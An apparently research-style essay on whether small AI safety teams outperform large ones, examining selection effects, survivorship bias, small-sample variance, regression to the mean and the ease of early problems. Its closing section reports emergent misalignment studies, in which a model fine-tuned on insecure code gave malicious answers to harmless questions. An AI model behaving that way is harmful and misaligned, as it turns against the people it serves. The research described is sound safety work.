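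Sorting can hide a real advantage of small teams if labs get the first pick. When the large lab takes the best forty of the 100 candidates, a team of four that chooses next gets people who average 0.20 standard deviations above the mean, against the lab's 0.96. Suppose each standard deviation of ability doubles output and being on a small team makes people 50% more productive. The small team's members would still produce about 18% less each than the lab's, and an observer would conclude that small teams were worse. If the small team chose first, the lab's forty would average 0.77, and the gap in ability would be 1.33 standard deviations in the small team's favour.

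The obvious way to find out which teams get first choice of candidates is to track where people who passed the same screen went to work. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, but the results cannot be used for this because replying was voluntary and the employer categories overlap. Of 18 respondents from one cohort, 94% counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a frontier lab.

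On the available evidence, sorting by ability probably makes the most famous small groups look better than their size alone would, because their leaders had strong records before starting them. It is much less clear that the other small groups, which make up most of the census, have better people than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and they may well have weaker ones.

### Is attracting able people a benefit of being small?

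Supporters of small teams can reply that this sorting is no reason to discount the teams' success. If the best researchers prefer small groups, then being small helps a team recruit them. Members' ability would then be a mediator, one of the ways small size improves results, but the size effect as defined here holds ability fixed and so excludes this benefit.

The reply is a good one for a founder deciding how big a group to build. If excellent people would join her at five staff but not at fifty, that is a reason to stay small. But she needs to check that the size is what attracts them. Safe Superintelligence promised its recruits freedom from product deadlines as well as a lean team, and a non-profit with fifty staff could offer the same freedom. People may also come for the research topic or her reputation, and she could keep both while growing.

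A manager who splits a department of forty into ten groups of four still has the same forty people, so any immediate improvement has to come from how they work together. The size effect is therefore the right number for this decision. It is also the right number for a researcher choosing between two jobs, who will be equally able in either. Better colleagues might still help, but the impressive records of a team's members don't show that a newcomer would produce more by joining them.

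For a funder who cares about the whole field, the reply only partly works. Suppose a researcher would finish two projects a year at either a lab or a small non-profit. If she moves from the lab to the non-profit, the non-profit looks more productive, but the field gains nothing because the lab loses the same number of projects. The field gains only if she does better work at the non-profit or would otherwise have left AI safety. Some people might leave the field otherwise. One commenter on Kidd's article thought safety researchers at frontier labs had greatly set back progress on safety, and someone who believes that might work at a small non-profit but never at a lab.

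## Failures that go uncounted

Any comparison of small and large teams starts from a list of teams, and teams that fail tend to drop off such lists. The size of the resulting survivorship bias in AI safety is unknown because nobody kept a complete list. Finance researchers built a complete list for mutual funds, which gives an idea of how large the error can be.

### Mutual funds that disappeared

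Companies close mutual funds that do badly or merge them into others. In 1996 that happened to 242 of the 4,555 stock funds tracked by Lipper, a data company. *Dead-and-Buried Funds Would Alter 'Averages'* (Damato, 1997) describes how such closures changed Lipper's averages. Lipper originally reported an average return of 13.39% for 1986, using 568 funds. By 1997 its figure for the same year had risen to 14.65%, because it was averaging only the 434 funds still in business. This implies that the other 134 had returned an average of about 9.3%.

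An error of this size can change the conclusion. The economist Burton Malkiel found that funds that lasted from 1982 to 1991 gained 17.09% a year, close to the 17.52% of the S&P 500 share index. When he included every fund that existed in each year, the average fell to 15.69%, almost two percentage points below the index.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) uses a longer record, covering 2,071 American stock funds that existed at some point between 1962 and 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, and these had done about four percentage points a year worse than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07 points in one-year samples, but by one point in samples longer than fifteen years. Companies seem to judge a fund on several years of returns, so a fund that does badly can stay in the data for years before it disappears. The early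 years of a long sample have therefore lost more of their bad funds than the recent years have. If AI safety groups disappear in the same way, most of last year's failures can still be found, but the groups of 2018 look better than they were because more of their failures are missing.

Carhart and colleagues could find no returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source. So even a careful search for failures can miss the small ones.

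A fund's disappearance doesn't prove that it failed. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, companies merged or closed 23% of the worst-performing quarter of American stock funds within five years, but also 10% of the best-performing quarter. The bias is also not always large. Damato reported that when the data company Morningstar added dead funds back to its records for the decade before 1997, the average return of American stock funds did not seem to change. Another firm found that some categories of fund did better when dead funds were included. Knowing that failures are missing is therefore not enough to tell how much their absence biases the results.

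### Why risky practices look good

*Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) applied the same reasoning to management advice. People learn from the organisations they can see, which are mostly survivors, and books and the business press favour the most successful of those. Denrell showed that a risky practice can then look beneficial even if it makes no difference on average.

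Suppose 100 research groups each put all their effort into one idea, while another 100 spread theirs over several. Half of the concentrated groups produce ten good results each, and the other half produce none. The groups that spread their effort produce five each. Both approaches average five results per group. But if the groups with no results close, an observer sees 50 concentrated groups with ten results each and 100 others with five, and concludes that concentrating doubles output.

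Denrell expected observers to overrate practices such as concentrating resources. A group of four rarely has the people to run more than one or two projects, so most small groups are concentrated by necessity. Mutual funds show a similar link between risk and disappearance. Carhart and colleagues found that "aggressive growth" funds disappeared at a rate of 4.5% a year, compared with 2.9% for long-term growth funds.

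Some of the traits that people admire in founders also make failures worse. Denrell had this idea at a seminar on people who start several companies, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Krakovsky, 2004). The speaker praised these founders for persisting after early failures and winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought a spectacular failure would require the same qualities, since a bad project costs most when its founder persists and persuades others to pay for it. Even people who know about a failure may not learn much from it, because they tend to call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not.

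### Why a small team's failure is quieter

In five studies with 1,238 participants, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020), in *Hidden failures*, found that people were reluctant to share what they had learned from failing, even when it contained more useful information than their successes did. Eskreis-Winkler (2026), in *The Failure Gap*, found that people underestimate how often things go wrong in more than thirty areas of life, and traced this to the under-reporting of failure. For example, people think one weapon gets past airport security for every five that actually do.

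Members of large teams presumably feel the same reluctance, but there are more of them. Suppose each person who worked on a failed project has a 10% chance of mentioning it in public, independently of the others. The chance that somebody mentions the failure is then 34% for a team of four and 97% for a team of thirty-two. The independence assumption is doubtful, because one confidentiality agreement can bind all thirty-two people. Without such an agreement, though, a large team's failure is hard to keep quiet even if nearly everyone on the team would prefer to.

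A small group may also leave nobody in charge of explaining what happened. AI Safety Support, a charity that coached people who wanted to enter the field, had been inactive for some time before its head announced an indefinite pause. The head kept the announcement short, expecting never to write a longer explanation if they waited.

Readers then had to guess at the reasons. One wrote that the charity had closed only because it lacked money, but its head also cited burnout. The charity had run out of funds while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, and by then the head no longer wanted to run the project even with full funding. A possible donor had held back because they took the fund's delay as a sign of doubts about the charity, when in fact the fund was short of money.

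None of this reflects badly on the charity's work, which was not research. But a research group that closed for the same reasons could leave half-finished experiments that nobody writes up, and an outsider could not tell whether the group had been slow, unlucky or just short of money.

### What happens when only successes count

Suppose forty teams of 4 people and five teams of 32 all work for a year. Each group has 160 people in total and produces four successes, each from a different team. Both groups therefore have 2.5 successes per 100 people, so team size makes no difference to output per person.

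Now suppose observers count only the teams that succeeded. The four successful small teams have 16 members, so their rate is 4 successes per 16 people, or 25 per 100. The four successful large teams have 128 members, which gives about 3.1 per 100. Small teams now look eight times as productive, which is just the ratio of the team sizes, 32 to 4. If every team in the comparison has exactly one success, output per person is one divided by team size, so the smallest team always has the highest rate.

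The reason is that 36 of the 40 small teams in this example fail, so the count omits their 144 members. Only one large team fails, which omits 32 people. Someone who joined a small team at random would have a 10% chance of being on a successful one, compared with 80% for a large team.

Finding some of the failures helps less than one might hope. In the next table, observers know about all five large teams, whose rate is therefore the correct 2.5 per 100 people, but find only some of the failed small ones:

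| Failed small teams found | Small-team members counted | Successes per 100 people | Compared with large teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 36 | 16 | 25.0 | 10 times |
| 9 of 36 | 52 | 7.7 | 3.1 times |
| 18 of 36 | 88 | 4.5 | 1.8 times |
| 27 of 36 | 124 | 3.2 | 1.3 times |
| 36 of 36 | 160 | 2.5 | equal |

An observer who found half of the failed small teams would still conclude that small teams produce almost twice as much per person as large ones. Finding three quarters of them would still leave a false advantage of about 30%, which is big enough to influence a funder.

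Missing failures can also distort comparisons of calendar time. Small groups often depend on grants that last six months or a year, and may have to stop if a project takes longer. Suppose that a project is equally likely to need 6, 12, 18 or 24 months, whatever the size of the team. Small teams have money for 12 months, while large teams can continue until they finish. The projects that small teams finish take 9 months on average, and those that large teams finish take 15. Small teams seem to need 40% less time, but only because the slower half of their projects were never finished and are missing from the average.

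### Grants, including the ones that came to nothing

Funders have something close to a full denominator, since they know everybody they paid. The best public use of such a record in AI safety is still Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which followed up grants from two rounds at least two years after the fund made them. Sempere judged each grant against what one could have expected from it:

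| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, and six had unclear outcomes. The success rate was therefore between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if they all succeeded. Sempere estimated a lower rate of 30 to 40%, which is closer to the 41% of the money that went to successful grants. The six unclear grants were the largest on average, at about $48,000 each.

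These figures cover small, speculative projects in general, and some of the grants were not for research. One paid for videos about AI alignment and another for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere relied on quick internet searches and found, after following up a few grants, that some people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The figures also leave out five grants, worth $195,000, because Sempere had a possible conflict of interest. Individuals seem to have done better than organisations, but there were few organisations to compare them with. The data are also old. Nobody seems to have published the same figure for projects at large labs, so a success rate of 48% doesn't favour either side.

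This evaluation suggests that failures are even harder to see than the table implies. Sempere wrote up every grant but published only two of the write-ups, partly to spare people who had produced nothing. Sempere also noticed that people who had already done similar work did much better, and suggested that many of them start unpaid and get funding after showing they can do the work. In that case, many attempts fail before the first grant, and even a complete list of grants omits those attempts.

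Later follow-ups on the fund's grants are less thorough. *Review of Past Grants* (2024) searched the fund's public database and found a $100,000 grant for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Nearly two years later, there was no sign of the game. The review also mentions independent researchers with no published papers but doesn't count them, and it picked its examples because they looked bad. In the discussion below the review, the fund manager who had assessed the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and called this the default outcome for almost any project at such an early stage.

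In the same discussion, another member of the fund's staff wrote that grantees submit progress reports every six months, so a much better record of failures probably exists, but it is private. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, and Sempere's 23 are less than 3% of them. In their report on the 327 grants that the fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues wrote that 52 grantees had asked for no public report. The fund's successor expects most of its grants to return little or nothing. It has promised quarterly reports that include private grants in the totals. These would help if they also gave the size of each team.

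Astral Codex Ten's grant programme has been more open about failures. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) reviews two rounds of grants one by one. One researcher found his project harder than expected and returned the money. Some other grantees never replied, and the programme's organiser could find no trace of their work. A small team had been writing software to check the designs of drug trials, but it dropped the idea when GPT-4 came out and became an AI safety group called Confirm Labs. A list of safety groups would show Confirm Labs as a new entry, without the project it had abandoned.

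Most of these grants had nothing to do with AI safety, and the updates are largely in the grantees' own words, but they show what the organiser saw when the slow teams were as visible as the fast ones. He was disappointed that people with strong credentials usually did better than "small scrappy startups". The team whose speed impressed him most was a start-up, the prediction-market company Manifold, which created about five new institutions in the time some other grantees took to work out a business plan. But many people with interesting ideas for start-ups "ended up kind of floundering". Someone who had heard only of Manifold could easily have concluded that start-ups are fast, but the organiser knew about the others too and concluded that some people work ten times faster than others.

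### What lists of organisations leave out

The 2025 census of technical AI safety organisations lists three of its 70 entries as closed: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an alignment group at New York University. All three were well known, and the first had moved from technical research into advocacy. The New York group, with five people, was the only recorded closure among the census's 39 groups of five or fewer.

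Three closures is implausibly few. By 2025 the 70 groups listed had existed for about 280 years in total, so the closure rate was 1.1% a year. American mutual funds disappeared at a rate of 3.6% a year. Three-person non-profits that depend on short grants are unlikely to last longer than mutual funds, so the census probably missed most of the groups that had closed. Its compiler relied on organisations' websites, and a group that folded in 2022 may no longer have one. A companion list of 45 non-technical organisations has no column for closures, and it omits AI Safety Support.

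*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) is a contractor's personal account of a more thorough search, which found more failures. The contractor spent several weeks that spring trying to find every AI safety organisation for MATS, and kept coming across websites by people who "got excited one weekend", wrote about how important the problem was, added contact details and then did nothing further. The contractor jokes that there are a million of these but gives no real count.

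These sites should not all be counted as failed small teams. The contractor was looking for policy and training groups as well as research groups, and many of the sites may never have had a single full-time member. Including them all would make small teams look less successful than they are, just as leaving out real closures makes them look more successful. Some of the groups may also still be active. The contractor later heard that the one behind the site given as an example might be working quietly. To count fairly, researchers should define an attempt before looking at the results, for example as one person working full-time for three months.

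### Failed projects inside large organisations

Defenders of small teams can rightly answer that large organisations hide failures too. The fund manager who assessed the video game grant admitted in the same discussion that he had wasted many years of engineering time on failed efforts at his own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, though he thought its successes had more than made up for them. A commenter on the contractor's notes recalled that the non-profit Ought had changed direction several times, and had even run a prediction market, before it arrived at the research tool Elicit. People who know Elicit have little reason to hear about those earlier efforts. Something similar happened with mutual funds. Of the 725 that disappeared, 417 had merged into other funds, so the customers' money stayed invested while the poor record ended.

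Whether unreported failures distort the comparison depends on whether people count successes per project or per person. Suppose a lab has 160 people in twenty groups of eight. Four groups succeed, and the lab never mentions the sixteen that fail. Outsiders who count projects see four successes and no failures, which greatly overstates the lab's success rate. Outsiders who divide by total staff get the correct rate of 2.5 successes per 100 people, because the 128 people on the failed projects are still on the payroll. But when an independent team of four fails and closes, its members drop out of the staff count too.

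A large organisation's staff can be counted even if it is extremely secretive. According to estimates in the contractor's notes, Safe Superintelligence has about 50 employees and has raised $3 billion, yet its whole public output appears to be a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. Nobody outside can tell whether its research is going well. But anyone calculating the field's published results per person can include those 50 employees, which they couldn't do for a team nobody has heard of.

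The defenders have a better case on calendar time. A lab that gives up on slow projects after twelve months would have the same misleadingly short nine-month average as the small teams that run out of money. Labs may even be more willing to give up, since they can move people to another project. The founder of a three-person group may have no other project and may keep going until the money runs out. If so, leaving out failed projects would make large organisations look faster than they are.

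## Why the best and the worst results come from small groups

Even with a complete record of AI safety teams, including every failure, small teams would probably rank both highest and lowest in output per person if size made no difference to anyone's work. One brilliant or hopeless member makes up a quarter of a team of four but only a fortieth of a team of forty, so averages over a few people vary much more than averages over many.

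A simple rule gives the amount of variation. If individual output has a standard deviation of σ, and a team consists of n people who come at random from the same pool, the standard deviation of the team's average output is

σ / √n

For teams of 4 this is σ/2, and for teams of 36 it is σ/6.

*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) is named for this rule because ignorance of it has cost people so much money. One of its examples is kidney cancer. The American counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, and many are next to each other, so the low rates are not evidence that country life is healthy. Counties in both groups have few inhabitants. In a county of 100 people, a single death is enough to move the rate from among the lowest in the country to among the highest.

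### The small-schools movement

In the late 1990s the Gates Foundation began paying for smaller schools across the United States. The *2009 Annual Letter* (Gates, 2009) put the foundation's grants for better high schools at more than $2 billion over nine years, though some of that money paid for changes to teaching and the curriculum. Supporters of small schools pointed out that an unusually large share of the best-performing schools were small.

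Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at fifth-grade scores from 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as one would expect if size didn't matter. But nine of the 50 worst schools were also in that group. Across all the schools, size had almost no relation to scores. In eleventh grade, students at larger schools did better on average, perhaps because those schools could offer more subjects and more specialised teachers.

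*The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) shows the same pattern in North Carolina's school awards. Every year the state honoured the 25 schools whose students had improved most. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. The state also sent assistance teams to schools with very poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools that received them were in the smallest 40%. Average improvement did not differ significantly by size, but its variance was more than four times as large among the smallest schools as among the largest.

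Kane and Staiger pointed out that a large school could have raised its chances of an award by splitting into smaller units, though this would also have raised its chances of getting an assistance team. Similarly, if a lab of forty people split into ten groups of four, one group would probably soon be near the top of a ranking and another near the bottom, even though nobody's work had changed.

Wainer's conclusion that the small-schools money had in effect only increased variation now looks too harsh, at least for New York City. The city opened more than a hundred small high schools and held lotteries when too many students applied. Comparing lottery winners with losers removes the selection effect. Bloom and Unterman (2012), in *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates*, found that 67.9% of students who enrolled in a small school graduated within four years, against 59.3% of comparable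 students elsewhere. A later analysis of four graduating classes found a gain of 9.5 percentage points, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City’s experiment with small high schools* (2019). Abdulkadiroğlu, Hu and Pathak (2013), in *Small High Schools and Student Achievement*, also used the lotteries and found better test scores and higher college enrolment. The city's small schools therefore seem to have helped students, even though the ranking argument for small schools was a bad one.

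However, the lotteries don't show that size was the cause, because the new schools also had start-up money, outside help, and teachers and principals who had chosen to be there. Schwartz, Stiefel and Wiswall found in *Do Small Schools Improve Performance in Large, Urban Districts?* that newly created small schools in the city raised graduation rates but older small schools did not. If size alone were responsible, the older small schools should have raised them too.

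### Thirty-nine teams of 4 and five teams of 36

The 2025 census counted 39 small groups and five large ones. To see what chance alone would do in such a field, we can assume that each small group has exactly 4 people, each large group has exactly 36, and all 336 people come at random from the same pool.

If output follows a normal curve, the best of 39 teams lies on average 2.15 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five lies 1.16 above it. Multiplying by the standard deviation for each size of team gives:

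best small team: 2.15 × σ/2 ≈ 1.1σ above the mean

best large team: 1.16 × σ/6 ≈ 0.2σ above the mean

The worst teams are equally far below the mean. On average, about fourteen small teams would rank above the best large team and another fourteen below the worst large team. A large team would come first less than once in 10,000 tries. Anyone who asked what the top ten teams had in common would usually find that all ten were small.

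This ranking is by output per person. In a ranking by total output, the teams of 36 would nearly always come first. The same rule applies to a team's average calendar time per project, with n as the number of projects. The average for a lab that finished nine projects last year varies only a third as much as the time of a team that finished one, so both the shortest and the longest averages will mostly belong to teams with few projects.

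The calculation assumes that members' outputs are independent, but colleagues share ideas, equipment and managers, so they often do well or badly together. If the correlation between two teammates is ρ, the standard deviation of the team's average becomes σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). With a correlation of 0.2, the best small team would be about 1.4σ above the mean and the best large one about 0.5σ. With a correlation of 1, everyone on a team would produce the same amount, and averages would vary by the same amount at every team size. Even then, a small team would come first 89% of the time, because 39 of the 44 teams are small.

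It also assumes a normal curve. If a few people produce most of the results, the best team is further from the mean than the worst. In the earlier case, each standard deviation of ability triples output, and people average 1.8 units. The best of the 156 people on small teams would typically produce about 18 units, which would raise their team's average to nearly 6. On a team of 36, the same person would raise the average by only about half a unit. The worst team can be at most 1.8 units below the mean, because output can't be negative. Heavy tails therefore make the top of the ranking exaggerate the merits of small teams even more, while making their failures look less dramatic.

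### Why successful small teams seem more talented

Small teams can also seem to have better people than large ones when they don't. This happens if either talent or resources can bring success, and large teams have more resources. In the following made-up example, 20 out of 100 teams of each size are very able:

| Kind of team | Teams | Chance of success | Successful teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, very able | 20 | 50% | 10 |
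| Small, ordinary | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Large, very able | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Large, ordinary | 80 | 50% | 40 |

Ten of the 14 successful small teams (71%) are very able, compared with 12 of the 52 successful large teams (23%). Someone who looked only at successful teams would conclude that able people prefer small groups, although talent is equally common in both. They might also miss that large teams succeeded almost four times as often.

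In Berkson's paradox, two traits that are unrelated in a whole population can become related among its successful members, because those who lacked one usually needed the other to succeed. An ordinary team with few resources rarely succeeds, so the teams that succeed with few resources tend to be unusually able. This could partly explain why people who lead well-known small safety groups have strong records, even if able researchers had no preference for small groups.

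The paradox depends on resources making up for a lack of talent. If ordinary large teams succeeded only 6% of the time, very able teams would be ten times as likely to succeed as ordinary ones, whether small or large, and 71% of the successful large teams would be very able too. Ordinary large teams could do this badly in research where a big computing budget doesn't help people who choose the wrong experiments. The paradox is more likely to matter where a large team can succeed by running every obvious test.

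### Following this year's leaders

One way to find out how much of the small teams' lead was luck is to pick this year's leading small teams and see how they do next year. A team's output depends partly on things that last, such as its members' ability, and partly on things that don't, such as a lucky first experiment. If r is the share of the variance between teams that comes from lasting differences, then

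expected lead next year = r × lead this year

Suppose a team scores 1.1σ above the average, and r is the correlation between teams' scores in one period and the next. On average, the team would keep all of its lead in the next period if r were 1, half if r were 0.5, and none if r were 0. This fall towards the average is called regression to the mean, and it happens even if the team works as well as before.

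Small groups usually fall back further after a good result because chance affects their results more. Kane and Staiger estimated that temporary factors caused 56% of the variation in average student improvement among the smallest fifth of North Carolina schools and 34% among the largest fifth. If a small school and a large school were each ten points above average one year, the small one would keep about 4.4 points of its lead and the large one about 6.6. Both would keep somewhat less as teachers left and other lasting conditions changed.

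People tend to find other explanations. Wainer notes that small hospitals often win praise for an exceptional year and then slip back towards the average. Observers blame the decline on too many patients coming because of the hospital's fame. In 1999 the schools of Provincetown, Massachusetts, showed the state's biggest improvement in test scores. The *Boston Globe* ran a long article on how they had changed their teaching, but gave the number of students tested, 22, only in its detailed table of results.

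For AI safety, following the top eight of the 39 small teams would be better than following only the winner, because luck could again raise or lower a single team's result the next year. In the normal example, the eight would average about 0.7σ above the mean. If that lead were all luck, their average the next year would fall within about 0.35σ of the mean 95% of the time. The researchers would have to choose the eight before seeing the new results and keep following any that closed or grew.

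Truthful AI has passed an informal version of this test, because it kept producing notable work after its emergent misalignment paper. Pure luck is therefore unlikely to explain its success, although the paper's fame probably also attracted collaborators and attention. But the test can't show which lasting difference is responsible, and the lead could come from Owain Evans's ability as easily as from having three staff.

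### The case for many small bets

Some people see the wide variation in small teams' results as a reason to fund them. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, the sociologist James Evans (not Owain Evans of Truthful AI) argued that funders of science should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, largely disconnected efforts. He accepted that "most things are going to fail". A failed project can lose only the money spent on it, while a major discovery may be worth far more than all the failures cost. A funder who believes this should care more about the best results than about the average.

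By the same argument, a field of small teams can get results quickly even when none of the teams is especially fast. Suppose again that a project is equally likely to take 6, 12, 18 or 24 months. If nine teams work on the same problem independently, the first will finish after about six and a half months on average. But each team still takes 15 months on average, and the funder has paid for nine teams to get one early result. The benefit also depends on the delays being each team's own bad luck, because if the problem itself is hard, all nine will be slow.

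A large organisation could get the same benefit by running nine independent groups, if its managers could avoid making them all follow the same plan. This is therefore a reason to make many separate attempts, and it holds equally well if small and large teams have the same average speed. For a manager with one team and one deadline, the extra variation is a risk because the team gets only one attempt.

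The evidence on whether small groups produce more of the biggest successes is disputed. Singh and Fleming argued in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010) that collaboration makes very poor inventions less likely and extremely successful ones more likely, because collaborators reject more bad ideas and have more ideas to combine. Their argument challenges both the use of the σ/√n rule and the funding argument. The rule treats a team's result as the average of its members' contributions, but a team that can recognise its best idea may drop the rest. If everyone in the 44 teams had one idea and each team pursued only its best, the top small team and the top large team would do about equally well, because the small teams would have 156 ideas in total and the large teams 180. The worst large team would do far better than the worst small one.

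*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* argues that whether teams beat lone inventors depends on how far an invention can be split into parts. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) attributes the apparent originality of small teams' scientific papers largely to how researchers measured it.

Even researchers who defend the small-team advantage don't describe it as speed. James Evans said that others take longer to appreciate small teams' work. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, found that small teams' most transformative work takes a decade or more to show its effect. A funder who can wait that long may still want to back small teams.

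## Easy early problems in new research areas

A team can also finish early because its problem was easy. The newness of a research area is probably a confounder, since new areas tend to have both small teams and simple questions. Once researchers answer those, the remaining questions may need more people, equipment and time.

In the following made-up example, every project takes 6 months in a new area and 18 months in an old one, whatever the size of the team:

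| Kind of team | Projects in new areas | Projects in old areas | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 | 20 | 8.4 months |
| Large | 20 | 80 | 15.6 months |

Small teams seem to need 46% less time overall, although they are no faster than large teams within new areas or within older ones. The gap exists only because older areas have both larger teams and problems that take longer to solve. If either difference were absent, an area's age could not make small teams look faster.

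### Team sizes as fields age

There is fairly good evidence that teams grow as a field ages. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, followed 72 fields, such as combinatorics and materials science, through a large online archive of papers. The average paper had 2 authors among roughly the first 2.5% of a field's papers and 4.5 in the last stage of the field's decline. Citations were highest in the second stage, before the field reached its peak, so ranking teams by citations would also favour those that arrived early.

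However, a field's late papers are also its most recent, and large teams have become more common in all areas of science, as *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) points out. Some of the growth from 2 authors to 4.5 would probably have happened even if the fields had not aged. The fields are also far broader than a line of work like emergent misalignment, and many lasted for decades.

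### Whether discoveries get harder

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, tried to measure the difficulty of discoveries directly. He assumed that large asteroids and large mammals are easier to find than small ones, and that light chemical elements are easier to find than heavy ones, which are rarer and less stable. He then fitted a curve of the form

ease of discovery in year t ∝ e^(−rt)

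where r is the rate at which discoveries get harder. The last column of the table gives the share of the year-to-year variation that the curve accounts for.

| Discoveries | Period | r per year | Time for ease to halve | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets (mostly asteroids) | 1802–2008 | 0.0250 | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | 0.0258 | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | 0.0075 | 93 years | 35% |

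Discoveries can get harder without becoming less frequent if scientific effort grows enough to compensate. In Arbesman's model, the number of discoveries per year is ease multiplied by scientific effort. Zoologists kept describing about 250 new mammal species a decade, and the number of known minor planets grew roughly exponentially even as the new ones got smaller.

The weak point is using size to measure ease of discovery. A small asteroid was very hard to find in 1802 but may be routine to find with a modern telescope, so a fall in average size doesn't show that astronomers had to work harder for each one. Arbesman also noted that most mammals are small, so the trend may partly reflect which species were left to find. And he chose subjects where people search for a limited stock of objects, which makes running out more likely than in research where answering one question leads to others.

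In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) defined research productivity as the growth rate of some result divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but the latest doublings in their data needed more than 18 times as many researchers as those of the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, they estimated that research productivity for chips fell by 6.8% a year. They found that it fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and about 10% a year for the average firm.

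Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned measuring progress by constant percentage gains, though it accepted that research gets harder by that measure. Doubling from 2,000 transistors adds 2,000, while doubling from 2 billion adds 2 billion. If each added transistor counts equally, 18 times as many researchers achieved a million times as much, so productivity rose more than 50,000-fold.

Another objection is that research as a whole may not be getting harder, because new technologies could keep replacing old ones even as productivity falls within each. Bloom and colleagues answered that research productivity across the whole American economy fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the early 2000s. They calculated that figure from economic growth, which depends on much besides research. But even if the objection were correct, it would support the explanation that small teams are fast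 because they work on easy early problems, since a team could stay fast by always moving to the newest area.

The bigger problem for that explanation is that these declines are slow. If safety research got harder at the same rate as chip research, a project that took 8 months when an area was new would take 9 months after a year and three quarters. That increase could hardly make small teams look twice as fast. Easy problems might run out much sooner if their supply depends on how much research is done rather than how much time passes. Bloom and colleagues suggested something like this for chips, where research productivity may have fallen quickly because research effort rose so sharply. In that case, a few hundred people entering a new area could answer its easy questions within months.

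They also pointed to earlier work by Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors' age at first patent and the size of research teams had both risen. Jones argued that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. If so, an older area may need several specialists where a new one needs only one person, which would explain why older areas have larger teams.

### New subjects in AI safety

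AI safety has many young areas. A 2026 count covered every paper at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, since 2019. A language model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 2,328 papers on AI safety:

| Year | Safety papers | All papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
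| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Three quarters of the safety papers came out in 2025 and 2026. Adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them, was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overtook it in 2023 and is now the largest subject overall, with 657 papers. Work on testing for dangerous capabilities (55 papers), monitoring models (53), and model scheming and deception (34) grew from almost nothing in the last few years. Control, which means getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to cause harm, still had only 9 papers.

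These counts miss blog posts and most unpublished work, where new subjects often start, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is unclear. They also don't show whether the problems are getting harder. Safety papers doubled between 2024 and 2025, while staff at safety organisations grew by about 21% a year, according to the 2025 census of those organisations. These figures don't establish that output per person rose, because a growing share of the papers comes from researchers outside the organisations usually associated with AI safety.

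### Emergent misalignment from 2025 on

Research on emergent misalignment is recent enough to trace from its beginning. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers at Truthful AI, Owain Evans's non-profit, discovered the phenomenon by accident while studying models' self-knowledge. They had trained models to prefer risky bets, and the models described themselves as "risk-seeking", although the training data didn't contain words like "risk".

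For their next experiment, the researchers adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 requests for code, each with an insecure answer, and trained a model on it. The model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment, meaning how well its aims matched human values, at 40. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist in Warsaw who is married to one of the researchers, Jan Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. But when they asked it harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, it gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set.

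The experiment took a curious team and a small dataset, and later studies suggest that this kind of work is cheap. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested ways to prevent the effect and used about 1,000 hours on single GPUs, the chips that train AI models. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is about $2,000, not counting preliminary experiments. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, May 2026) still used freely downloadable models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and trained small add-ons instead of the whole models. Both studies used fairly small models, whereas Truthful AI worked mainly with GPT-4o, so its costs will have been different.

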